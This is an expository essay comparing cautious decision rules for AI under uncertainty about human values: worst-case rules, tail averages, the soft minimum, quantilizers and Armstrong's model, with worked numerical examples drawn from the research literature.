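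## Taking the minimum, and milder forms of caution

The minimum rule picks the option whose lowest score across the candidate utility functions is highest. An AI that follows this rule gives up some average score in return for a guarantee that, if the true utility function is one of the candidates, the chosen option's true score is at least that lowest score.

Taking the minimum of the expectations also extends the floor to some utility functions that aren't on the list. Suppose the woman's true utility is 30% L and 70% R. A weighted average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so an option's true expected score is at least the lower of its expected scores under L and R. The coin flip between the cottage and the flat scores 0.5 under every such mixture. The floor therefore holds even if the AI is wrong about how she weighs quiet against company, as long as it has listed both goods.

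The guarantee holds only if the true preferences are on the list. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states this condition for an agent that learns from an expert. If the agent does no worse than the expert under the worst cost function in a set, it also does no worse under the true one, provided that the true one is in the set.

### Learning from a demonstrator

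Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a guarantee of this kind for an apprentice that learns a task by watching someone do it. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it stays on the road. The weights are unknown, except that they add up to 1 and none is negative, so more of a feature never lowers the reward.

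They treat the problem as a zero-sum game. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's. Let dᵢ be the amount of feature i that the apprentice expects to collect, minus the amount the demonstrator collects, with later amounts discounted. The opponent minimises w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, and the apprentice chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest. The highest minimum, v\*, is the value of the game.

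v\* can't be negative, because an apprentice that copied the demonstrator exactly would get 0 under any weights. Syed and Schapire need a longer argument, since their apprentice can only pick a deterministic policy at random at the start and keep to it, while the demonstrator may act randomly throughout. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The apprentice can then respond with the best policy for those weights, and some deterministic policy is always best. So the apprentice has a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator under the worst weights, and therefore under the true ones.

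Their algorithm finds such a policy by playing the game repeatedly. It starts with equal weights. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the demonstrator. After the last round, the apprentice picks one of the computed policies at random. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 100 only doubles it.

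The guarantee weakens only slightly when the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the features but not exactly equal to one. If the best weighted sum differs from the true reward by at most e in every state, the guarantee weakens by at most 2e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 points on a scale where the total reward can reach 100.

Syed and Schapire tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. One demonstrator drove fast, ignored collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. Its apprentice drove just as fast but had 0.5 per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and often left the road. Its apprentice drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road, as did an apprentice with no demonstrator. An older algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which matches the demonstrator's features, reproduced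 the faults of both demonstrators.

The second apprentice drove well because the designers had already told it that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. It can't have learned good driving from its demonstrator.

### How large a set

The floor holds only if the set is large enough, so designers need a way to choose its size. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) start from a single proxy and include every reward function of the same size within an angle θ of it. Two reward functions have an angle between them because each is a vector, with one number for each action in each state. The angle is measured after a projection that removes differences with no effect on behaviour, so an angle of zero means that the two functions rank all policies the same way.

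A policy also corresponds to a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each state. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the policy with the best worst case maximises this list's component along the proxy, minus tan θ times its component at right angles to the proxy. The penalty per unit of behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for is about 0.18 if θ is 10 degrees and 1.73 if it is 60.

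They also propose training on the proxy as usual but stopping when the ratio of the gain in proxy reward to the change in behaviour falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. They tested this in simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With early stopping, that fall never happened, but the AI lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because training stops as soon as reward would fall under any one function in the set, even though it would still rise under most of the others.

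If the designers overestimate θ, the AI stops too soon but still avoids the fall. Underestimating θ can be as bad as not stopping early.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, choose the set by probability. Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It adds models to the set, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then maximises the lowest expected reward under any model in the set.

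In the original housing problem, a β of 95% would keep both L and R, while a β of 40% would keep only L. Raising β therefore moves the agent from optimising its most probable candidate towards taking the full minimum, and the agent does not average the candidates at any value of β.

Because such an agent avoids anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor's expected reward in that sample exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

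They prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that, given a class of events of limited complexity, designers can set β high enough that, for any event in the class that has never happened, the agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause it. Designers don't have to describe the event beforehand. These results assume that the true world-model is on the agent's list, and computing the agent's beliefs exactly is intractable in general.

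### What the floor costs

A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the true one, but adding candidates can lower an option's minimum and never raise it. Suppose a treatment scores 10 under 999 candidates and 0 under one, while a placebo scores 1 under all of them. An AI that follows the minimum rule chooses the placebo, even if the candidate that gives the treatment 0 is absurd and has a probability of one in a billion. Armstrong's main argument against the minimum is also that it causes losses of this kind.

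*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Cohen and Hutter's cut-off helps because it usually excludes candidates with very little probability. But if an excluded candidate was the true one, the agent loses its protection.

Opposed candidates cause a different problem. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether a person likes or dislikes visitors, so its list contains both U and −U. An option that scores 3 under one scores −3 under the other, so the highest possible minimum is 0, which the AI gets by doing nothing that matters under U. In Syed and Schapire's game, designers who don't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both it and its negative. If they do this for every feature, v\* becomes zero and the apprentice can only imitate the demonstrator.

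This can happen even when the candidates aren't exact opposites. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, describe "decision paralysis", in which every possible action scores below zero on some objective, so doing nothing ranks highest. If an action has an independent 5% chance of a negative score on each objective, about 8% of actions have no negative scores when there are 50 objectives, and about 0.6% when there are 100.

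The rule therefore needs an acceptable default. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a robot vacuum cleaner, but not for a car at full speed. Syed and Schapire's apprentice has a useful default in the demonstrator's behaviour, and Cohen and Hutter's agent falls back on its mentor. Smith and colleagues suggest asking a mentor when a cautious rule rejects the action that a simple sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. If both rules select the same action, the AI needn't ask, even if that action is to do nothing.

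### Computing a worst case

Finding the best worst case can also be much harder than finding the best average. It is manageable when the uncertainty is only about the weights of a reward function. Syed and Schapire reduce it to a series of ordinary problems with known rewards, as does *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018).

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies uncertainty about what will happen. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses a probability distribution over outcomes. The learner knows the reward function but not the constraints on the adversary. An action's value is its lowest expected reward under any distribution the constraints allow.

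This relaxes realizability. One of the learner's hypotheses still has to be true, but each hypothesis describes only part of the environment and leaves the rest to the adversary. The learner's regret is the gap between its total reward and the total it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

Kosoy and Pathak prove that, in one linear version of the problem, a learner can run in polynomial time (its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem) while its regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. No learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the regret were exactly √T, the average shortfall per round would be 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

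In that version, the possible actions form a ball, as do the possible outcomes, and the constraints are linear. The problem becomes NP-hard with a small change, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex (for example, shares that add up to 1) or letting the actions form a shape with many flat faces. NP-hard means that no polynomial-time method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In these cases, finding the action with the best worst case is hard even for a learner that knows the constraints. In another example, finding that action is easy but learning the constraints is hard.

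These results suggest that an AI that guards against the worst case in both values and outcomes will usually have to approximate. They don't show that taking a minimum over candidate utility functions is itself hard, because the reward is known in all of them.

### Averaging the worst part

Several rules lie between the average and the minimum. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates and two options:

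| Option | Scores under the four candidates | Average | Average of the worst half | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10, 10, −10 | **5** | 0 | −10 |
| Q | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.5 | **3** | **2** |

The average of the worst half is a tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk. A smaller tail means more caution. A tail that includes everything gives the ordinary average, and one that includes only the worst quarter gives the minimum in this example.

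Unlike the minimum, tail averages take account of probability. If the candidate that gives P a −10 had a probability of only 1%, the worst half of P would average 9.6, and P would win easily. But tail averages still respond to very bad scores. If that candidate gave P a −1,000 instead, the worst half would average −10.2, even at 1%.

A simpler measure, value at risk, is just the score at the edge of the tail. For the worst half of P that score is 10, and it would still be 10 if the −10 were −1,000. Optimising a policy for value at risk is also NP-hard.

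Calculating a tail average takes some care when there are only a few candidates. Averaging every score at or below the edge would give 5 for P, since all four scores are at or below 10. Brown and colleagues use a definition that avoids this. If the tail has a probability of t, the tail average is the largest value, over all numbers σ, of

σ − (average shortfall below σ)/t.

For P with t = 1/2, the best σ is 10. One in four candidates falls 20 points short of that, so the average shortfall across all candidates is 5 and the tail average is 10 − 5/(1/2) = 0.

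The same score results if the AI thinks that each candidate's true probability could be up to twice the AI's estimate, and takes the lowest expectation consistent with that. The candidate that dislikes P then gets a probability of 50%, and P scores 0. A tail average is therefore a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with the set of distributions built around the AI's own estimates.

Brown and colleagues combine the tail average with the ordinary one in a method they call BROIL. It maximises

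k × (average) + (1 − k) × (tail average),

where k runs from 0 to 1. With the worst half as the tail, P scores 5k and Q scores 3 + 0.5k, so P wins only when k exceeds 2/3. With the worst quarter as the tail, k would have to exceed 8/9. Someone still has to choose both numbers, and the right choice depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues would want more caution from a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road than from a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern.

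For a known environment with a finite number of states, BROIL is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics.

In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Replacing them was expensive. Leaving them was cheap on average, but the risk of a very large cost grew as the machine aged. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and used the worst 1% as the tail. With k = 1, the factory never replaced anything. With k = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. With values in between, average reward fell a little and the tail improved a lot.

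In another experiment, an agent saw a single demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstration suggested that red was worse, but not by how much. A pure worst-case method avoided red, but it also tried to match the demonstration exactly and moved so randomly that it was sometimes slow to reach the exit. BROIL did better both on average and in the tail.

At full caution, the two versions of BROIL produced different routes. The version that measures performance relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells completely. The version that measures total reward took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the longer route crossed more of them. As with the minimum rule, the cautious choice depended on the reference point.

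Brown and colleagues scored every method in the grid against the AI's own probability distribution over reward functions rather than a known true reward. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL optimises its objective well, but not that the objective protects people if the distribution is wrong. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

### The soft minimum

The soft minimum has no fixed tail. If an option scores u₁, u₂ and so on under the candidates, its soft minimum is

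−(1/b) ln(p₁e^(−bu₁) + p₂e^(−bu₂) + …),

where b is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. As b approaches zero, the result approaches the average. As b grows, it approaches the minimum.

| b | Soft minimum of P | Soft minimum of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **4.61** | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | **3.46** |
| 1 | −8.61 | **3.05** |

The preference switches from P to Q when b is about 0.036. That number depends on the units of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the choice as doubling b.

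The logarithm and the factor of −1/b don't affect which option ranks highest, so the option with the highest soft minimum is always the one with the highest average of −e^(−bu). An AI that uses the soft minimum is therefore a Bayesian AI that replaces each candidate's score u with −e^(−bu) and then averages by probability. This function rises steeply when scores are low and flattens when they are high, so it has the same effect as diminishing returns.

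A defender of averaging can accept a soft minimum as a claim about how bad low scores really are, and then ask what evidence supports the chosen b. They can't accept the pure minimum this way, because it ignores probabilities, which an average can't do however the scores are transformed.

As with the minimum, the result depends on which scores the AI uses. A coin flip between the cottage and the flat can be better than both if the AI transforms the expected score under each candidate, but never if it transforms the score of each final outcome.

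An absurd candidate can also determine the AI's choice again. With b = 1, suppose an option scores 10 under every candidate except one, which has a one-in-a-billion probability and scores the option −21. Because e²¹ is about 1.3 billion, the AI prefers an option that scores 0 under every candidate. Limiting how low a score can go prevents this, but then the AI can't distinguish very bad outcomes from even worse ones.

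Smith and colleagues tested functions of this kind in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to deliver bottles without leaving broken ones behind. The agent received two rewards, one for performance and one for avoiding side effects. It transformed its estimate of each future reward, then added the results. One of the functions, 1 − e^(−x), ranks options exactly as a soft minimum with b = 1 does. Another used this formula for losses but ln(x + 1) for gains, so that large gains would still matter. They compared these and two other functions with an existing method that first tries to reach a threshold on the side-effect reward.

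After 5,000 episodes, all the methods performed about equally well. They differed in how many mistakes they made while learning, but none was clearly best. The split function came within 10% of the best score in five of nine versions of the breakable-bottle task, but in only three of nine versions of a task with doors. The threshold method did slightly better in a box-pushing task.

The scale of the rewards made a much larger difference. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the performance reward by 100, the plain exponential's score in the task with doors fell from 3.2 to −27.9, while the split function's rose from 4.3 to 4.9. But multiplying the side-effect reward by 100 lowered the split function's score in the breakable-bottle task from 5.6 to −4.3. The researchers had designed the functions for rewards roughly between −3 and 3, but the rewards in these tasks varied much more widely.

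The study gives little reason to prefer one curve to another, because the agents knew both rewards, had no uncertainty about human values, and were scored on a benchmark that was itself a weighted sum of performance and side effects. Researchers training language models have run a closer test, in which they combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models cautiously.

### Multiplying the scores

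The weighted product that Demski mentioned raises each candidate's score to the power of that candidate's probability and multiplies the results, giving u₁^p₁ × u₂^p₂ × …. Its logarithm is the probability-weighted average of the scores' logarithms, so this rule also averages the scores after transforming them.

The product rule is the only rule here that doesn't depend on the candidates' units. Doubling every score under one candidate multiplies each option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. When the AI divides 10 units of effort between quiet (51%) and company (49%), the product is highest with 5.1 units for quiet and 4.9 for company, even if every score for company doubles. Under the minimum rule, the same doubling moves the split from equal shares to 6.7 for quiet and 3.3 for company.

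However, the result depends heavily on the zero point. The product makes no sense for P until the AI raises all the scores above zero. If it adds 11 to every score, P gets 9.8 and Q gets 14.5. If it adds 100, P gets 104.6 and Q gets 103.5, so the choice switches from Q to P.

An option that scores zero under even one candidate is vetoed, however improbable that candidate is. If every option scores zero under some candidate, they all tie, and the AI needs another rule to choose between them.

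### Quantilizers

None of these rules helps with something that every candidate omits. Quantilizers limit the damage from such omissions by restricting how far the AI can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed them in a paper published in 2016. The abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

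A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person would do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by a utility function, which could be the average of the candidate utility functions, and keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

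A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody thought to list, is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI imitated the person. If a person's choice would cause a crash one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000 times, while a maximiser might cause one every time.

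The bound is weaker than it may look. If every crash-causing trade is also very profitable, they will all be in the top 1%, and the risk will reach the bound of one in 10,000. Over 100 such decisions, the bound on the total risk rises to 1%. The guarantee also assumes that the base behaviour is acceptable, but people sometimes do terrible things.

Suppose that people choosing a home for someone else pick a damp one 2% of the time, and that none of the AI's candidate versions of the person's preferences takes damp into account. A quantilizer with q = 10% chooses a damp home at most 20% of the time. With q = 2%, the bound is 100%, so the AI may choose a damp home every time.

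## The two rules applied to one problem

In 2021, Armstrong built a model that applies both rules to the same list of candidate variables. The AI is uncertain which of them matter. Neither rule can help with a variable missing from the list, so Armstrong assumes the list is complete, though he hopes AIs will eventually add variables as they learn more.

### Three kinds of variable

Armstrong sorts the variables by how they might matter:

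- Valuable variables add to the score in proportion to their size, and people trade them off against each other.
- Necessary variables have to stay above zero for the valuable ones to count at all. His example is the existence of conscious minds.
- Disaster variables do enormous harm if they go negative. His example is suffering.

A variable can appear on the list more than once. If happiness and sadness share a scale v, designers might list v as a valuable variable and v − ω as a disaster variable, where ω is the level below which things go very badly. To keep v between a and b, they could list both v − a and b − v as disaster variables.

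There are N₁ valuable, N₂ necessary and N₃ disaster variables on the list, of which only n₁, n₂ and n₃ really matter. Each candidate corresponds to one possible selection, σ, of the variables that matter. It gives the score

U_σ = S × H − D,

where S is the sum of the valuable variables in σ, and D is the sum of e^(−v) over the disaster variables in σ. H is a product with one factor for each necessary variable in σ. The factor is 1 if the variable is above zero and 0 if it isn't, so a single failure makes H zero. (In Armstrong's post, this product runs over the disaster variables by mistake, as a commenter pointed out.)

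The term e^(−v) is negligible when a disaster variable v is well above zero and grows exponentially as v falls below zero. It is 0.007 at v = 5, 1 at v = 0, and 148 at v = −5.

### The average and the minimum

The AI has no idea which selection is right, so it treats them all as equally likely. Its average, U, is then easy to work out. Each valuable variable is in a fraction n₁/N₁ of the candidates, so the average of S is n₁/N₁ times the sum of all the valuable variables. By the same reasoning, the average of D is n₃/N₃ times the sum of e^(−v) over all the disaster variables. If one necessary variable fails, a fraction n₂/N₂ of the candidates lose their first term, so the first term of U shrinks by a factor of 1 − n₂/N₂. (One passage in the post has n₃/N₃ here, which is another slip.)

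The minimum, μ, is the lowest U_σ. Because a candidate can combine any selection from one group with any selection from another, the worst candidate combines the worst selection from each. Assuming that the valuable variables are positive, the two rules compare as follows:

| Kind of variable | Average, U | Minimum, μ |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | counts all of them, at n₁/N₁ of their size | counts only the n₁ lowest, at full size |
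| Necessary | one failure removes a fraction n₂/N₂ of the first term | one failure removes the whole first term |
| Disaster | counts every e^(−v), at n₃/N₃ of its size | counts only the n₃ largest, at full size |

Armstrong thinks U is better for valuable variables, since by definition people trade them off against each other. If low values of a variable deserved special protection, the designers should also have listed it as necessary or disastrous.

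He finds little difference between the rules when a single disaster variable goes very negative. If one in ten such variables matters, the penalty in U is a tenth of the penalty in μ. Because the penalty is exponential, that factor of ten has the same effect as moving the variable by 2.3. The rules differ more when several disaster variables go very negative together. If n₃ is 1 and one variable has fallen to −5, the others can also fall to −5 without lowering μ, but each of them lowers U.

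Necessary variables produce the sharpest disagreement, and a small example without any disaster variables is enough to show it.

### A bargain and a repair

Suppose the four valuable variables have values 10, 8, 3 and 1, and two of them count. One of five possible necessary variables is actually necessary. There are six pairs of valuable variables and five choices of the necessary one, which makes 30 candidates. If nothing has failed, U = 22/2 = 11 and μ = 3 + 1 = 4.

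Now suppose the AI can double all the valuable variables by letting one particular necessary variable fail. The average of S doubles to 22, but a fifth of the candidates now score zero, so U is 22 × 0.8 = 17.6. The minimum is 0. An averaging AI lets the variable fail, and an AI that maximises μ does not.

Armstrong thinks U is most likely right here. He imagines a trillion trillion variables that might be necessary (10²⁴, printed as 1024 in some copies of the post), only one of which matters. An AI that maximises μ won't risk any of them for any gain. It acts as if all were necessary, although its own model implies that almost none are.

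With only five variables, the averaging AI's choice seems harder to accept. It takes any trade that raises the valuable variables by more than 25% in exchange for one failure. If the AI can repeat the doubling, U rises from 11 to 17.6 after the first failure, 26.4 after the second and 35.2 after the third, then stays at 35.2 after a fourth. The AI will therefore let at least three of the five variables fail. After three failures, there is a 60% chance that the one necessary variable has failed and everything else is worthless.

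Armstrong could reply that the candidates are wrong if people wouldn't take that gamble. If S were replaced by its square root, for example, the AI would stop after two failures. It would refuse even the first attempt only if people's utility rose by less than 25% when all the valuable variables doubled. Averaging can represent that preference, but someone has to tell the AI about it.

The minimum does worst when a necessary variable has already failed. Suppose the AI can then attempt a repair that has a one-in-a-million chance of success and requires cutting each valuable variable to 0.01.

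| Situation | Valuable variables | U | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 8, 3, 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Bargain: double the valuables, one failure | 20, 16, 6, 2 | 17.6 | 0 |
| One variable has already failed | 10, 8, 3, 1 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Attempted repair | 0.01 each | 0.016 | 0.00000002 |

The repair attempt gives μ a tiny positive value, so an AI that maximises μ gives up almost everything for it. It would make the same choice even if the valuable variables had started at a million each. An averaging AI would give up only about two millionths of a point for the same chance of repair.

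Both readings of the minimum rule lead to this choice. If the AI leaves things as they are, a candidate that needs the failed variable is certain to score zero, so the expectation of the minimum and the minimum of the expectations are both zero. If it attempts the repair, the lowest score is 0.02 with a probability of one in a million and zero otherwise, so the expectation of the minimum is 0.00000002. The minimum of the expectations is the same, because it belongs to a candidate that needs the failed variable and so depends on the same one-in-a-million chance.

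Milder forms of caution can avoid this. If the AI averages over the worst half of the candidates, leaving things as they are scores 4.2 and attempting the repair scores about 0.01. That rule would also narrowly accept the original bargain, which raises the score from 8 to 8.4. But if the AI averages over only the worst fifth, all six candidates in that group need the failed variable, and the problem returns in full.

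### Drawing lots

The two readings disagree about a variant of the bargain. Suppose the AI doubles the valuable variables and picks one of the five necessary variables at random to fail. One of them always fails, so the lowest score is always zero, and so is the expectation of the minimum. But each candidate needs only one of the five variables, which has an 80% chance of surviving. The lowest expected score under any candidate is therefore 0.8 × (6 + 2) = 6.4, compared with 4 for doing nothing, so an AI that maximises the minimum of the expectations accepts the bargain.

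In the zero-sum game that Wald used to interpret worst-case rules, the difference is when Nature, an imaginary hostile opponent, moves. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy maker whose data can't fully settle whether a new policy would help. She can benefit from randomising if Nature has to move before learning how the randomisation turns out, but she has no reason to randomise if Nature moves afterwards. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) similarly matches rules that take the worst case inside an expectation to a game in which Nature chooses after seeing the data.

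As with the coin flip between the cottage and the flat, the AI has to commit to the result in advance. Otherwise, once it knows which variable has failed, it will give up nearly everything for a one-in-a-million chance of repairing it.

Statisticians face the same kind of inconsistency. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) gives the example of a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then, after seeing the trial data, rejects a drug that satisfies it. The paper shows that people who choose a rule for its worst-case guarantee often have reason to abandon it once the data arrive. An agent that averages with a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem, because the plan that was best in advance is still best afterwards.

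### Building the reason into the average

Armstrong's main argument applies whatever the numbers are. He says that anyone who prefers a minimum to an average should have a good reason to expect it to work better, and if they do, they can use that reason to improve the average. If someone objects that averaging leads to problem P, we can ask how bad P is and how much people would give up to avoid it. The answer goes into the candidates or their probabilities, and the AI can then weigh P against everything else.

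He applies this even to mathematical guarantees. If a theorem limits how badly an AI can do by maximising μ, he argues, designers who knew the theorem could use it to construct a better U.

He admits that the comparison was unfair, because he constructed U with some care and then produced μ by taking a minimum over the same functions. Someone who wanted a good minimum could choose the functions more carefully and account for likely tradeoffs, but that would look a lot like constructing U. He had similarly suggested in an earlier comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that if the true function is a soft minimum over some unknown subset of features, the best approximation looks like a soft minimum over all of them, with different weights. His general claim is that a Bayesian mixture can do at least as well as any other objective that uses all our knowledge, though he says this is not fully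 proven.

*Knightian uncertainty*, an essay on the minimum of the expectations, reaches a similar conclusion from bets. Suppose someone faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must choose a drawer. Drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise wins a little over $99,000, for an average gain of $3 in box 1 and $5 in box 2. Drawer B always pays $2 in box 1 and $10 in box 2. If the person is cautious about which box they face but treats the odds inside each as ordinary chance, they compare the drawers' lowest averages, $3 for A and $2 for B. So a rule meant to be cautious picks A, which nearly always loses $1,000.

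The rule does this because it guards against only one source of uncertainty. Likewise, an AI that takes a minimum over candidate utility functions still gambles freely on what its actions will cause. Taking the worst case over every source of uncertainty wouldn't solve this, because almost any action has some remote chance of catastrophe.

The essay would put the caution into the utilities. Suppose a bet pays $101 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and costs $898 in the remaining case. It averages a tenth of a cent more than a certain $100, yet most people would sensibly take the $100, because the loss would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. If the same numbers are amounts of utility instead of dollars, they already include that hurt, so no further caution is needed.

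This is a good answer to someone who fears losses, but it is less helpful to someone who doubts the numbers, because that person has no particular loss to add to the calculation.

### Reasons that aren't probabilities

Some people want caution because they don't know the odds. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) describes the best-known case, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg. People tend to prefer betting on a ball from an urn they know is evenly split between two colours over one whose mixture they don't know, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability for the unknown urn explains this, because the two colours can't both have less than an even chance.

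An AI could face a similar choice. Suppose that exactly one of two variables, x and y, is necessary, and nobody has any basis for saying which. One plan destroys x, another destroys y, and a third flips a fair coin and destroys both if it lands on tails. An AI that maximises the minimum of the expectations strictly prefers the coin flip, because each of the other plans is certain to ruin everything if the variable it destroys is the necessary one. An averaging AI can't have that strict preference, because whatever probability it gives to x being necessary, at least one of the variables has at most an even chance of being necessary, and destroying that one is at least as good as flipping the coin.

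Making the loss larger won't help, because the loss is the same in all three plans. The AI could treat acting on unknown odds as bad in itself, but that penalty would reflect the AI's ignorance rather than anything the person values.

Armstrong might answer that this preference is a mistake, and *Knightian uncertainty* says as much. Defenders of averaging often add that agents who violate its axioms can be led through a series of trades that loses them money. In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski points out that this is itself a worst-case argument, since it imagines an adversary who offers exactly the wrong trades. A commenter objected that the real argument covers every case, because an agent with circular preferences suffers an unnecessary loss whenever it acts on them, whether or not anyone set out to exploit it. But circular preferences are different from Ellsberg's, and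 an AI that picks whichever option has the highest minimum does not have a circular ranking at any one time.

Armstrong is also right in a mathematical sense. Lim and Park start from a standard result about the game against Nature. If the game has an equilibrium, there is a "least favourable prior", a probability distribution under which the minimum rule's choice also has the highest average. This result applies to both the minimum of the expectations and minimax regret. An equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many candidates and options and the AI may randomise. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that a least favourable prior does not always exist, but shows that a version of the result still holds if "nonstandard" priors are allowed.

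But the least favourable prior is worked out backwards from the decision. In the example with five possible necessary variables, suppose an AI refuses to let the first variable fail in return for a doubling. Averaging supports this refusal if the AI counts only the two lowest valuable variables and gives the first variable at least a 50% probability of being the necessary one. Refusing the same bargain for each of the other variables requires at least 50% for that variable too. The five probabilities would then add up to at least 250%, but they can't exceed 100% because only one variable is necessary. If the AI may choose among all five at random, the supporting distribution changes again, to 20% each.

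Lim and Park make the general point that the least favourable prior depends on the decision problem, including the options available, and needn't be anything the decision-maker believes. So in the finite case, a reason for taking a minimum can always be rewritten as probabilities for one decision, but those probabilities may be useless for the next. Armstrong needs a single U that works for every decision.

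In some problems the least favourable prior does look like a reasonable belief. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* considers a forecaster who pays a logarithmic penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Under suitable conditions, the least favourable prior is the distribution with maximum entropy, which is roughly the most evenly spread one that fits what the forecaster knows. Someone with no other information might well adopt it, but they would have no similar reason to adopt a distribution that gives 50% to whatever variable is currently at risk.

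Refusing to assign probabilities has a drawback too. Lim and Park point out that if an agent starts with every possible distribution and updates each one separately, it learns nothing from data that every hypothesis allows, because it ends up with the same set it started with. In Armstrong's model, the AI could collect strong evidence that the first variable isn't necessary, but μ would still be zero when that variable failed, as long as a small doubt remained.

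They propose a compromise in which the decision-maker forms beliefs about what data will turn up, but can use any procedure after seeing the data, such as taking the worst case over a confidence region. Their example is an economist who can't put probabilities on every way a cash-transfer programme might work but has a good idea from earlier studies of what results to expect. An AI might similarly be able to predict people's answers much better than it can infer their values from them. Under the compromise, its plans would be consistent over time, and it would take the worst case over only the candidates that the answers left plausible.

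### The landmine objection

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked what happens if an adversary chooses which possibility is true. Suppose a vehicle has to get from A to B, and every route crosses places where an opponent may have laid a limited number of mines, some of them duds. If we can predict even roughly where the mines are, we can minimise the expected risk in the usual way. If we know only that the opponent wants to blow up the vehicle, we seem to need game theory to find the worst probability distribution over mine positions. The commenter thought this looked a lot like maximising μ.

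Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which has a 50% chance of working. Getting through is worth 10 by the north road and 6 by the south road, because the north road is faster. Hitting a working mine is worth 0.

| Route | Mine on north road | Mine on south road | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 10 | **7.5** |
| South | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| North with probability 3/8 | 5.625 | 5.625 | 5.625 |

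An averaging AI that thinks both positions equally likely goes north. An opponent who expects this puts the mine there, and the AI scores 5 on average. The AI can guarantee an average of 5.625, wherever the mine is, by going north three times in eight.

This is the minimum of the expectations, though, and μ gives a different answer. Because μ is itself a utility function, an AI that maximises it scores each final choice of road by its worst case, which is 5 for north and 3 for south. It therefore always goes north and gets 5, as the averaging AI did. That would be the right approach against an opponent who could lay the mine after seeing which road the vehicle had taken. The commenter's opponent has to lay it first, so the objection supports a different kind of worst-case reasoning from Armstrong's μ.

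Armstrong's argument can also account for the opponent. The averaging AI went wrong because it treated the mine's position as independent of its own plans. If it believes that the opponent can predict x, its probability of going north, then its expected score is the lower of 6 − x and 3 + 7x. This is highest at x = 3/8, so an ordinary expected-utility calculation produces the randomised plan. *Knightian uncertainty* likewise argues that an agent facing an adversary should be as paranoid as necessary and keep maximising expected utility.

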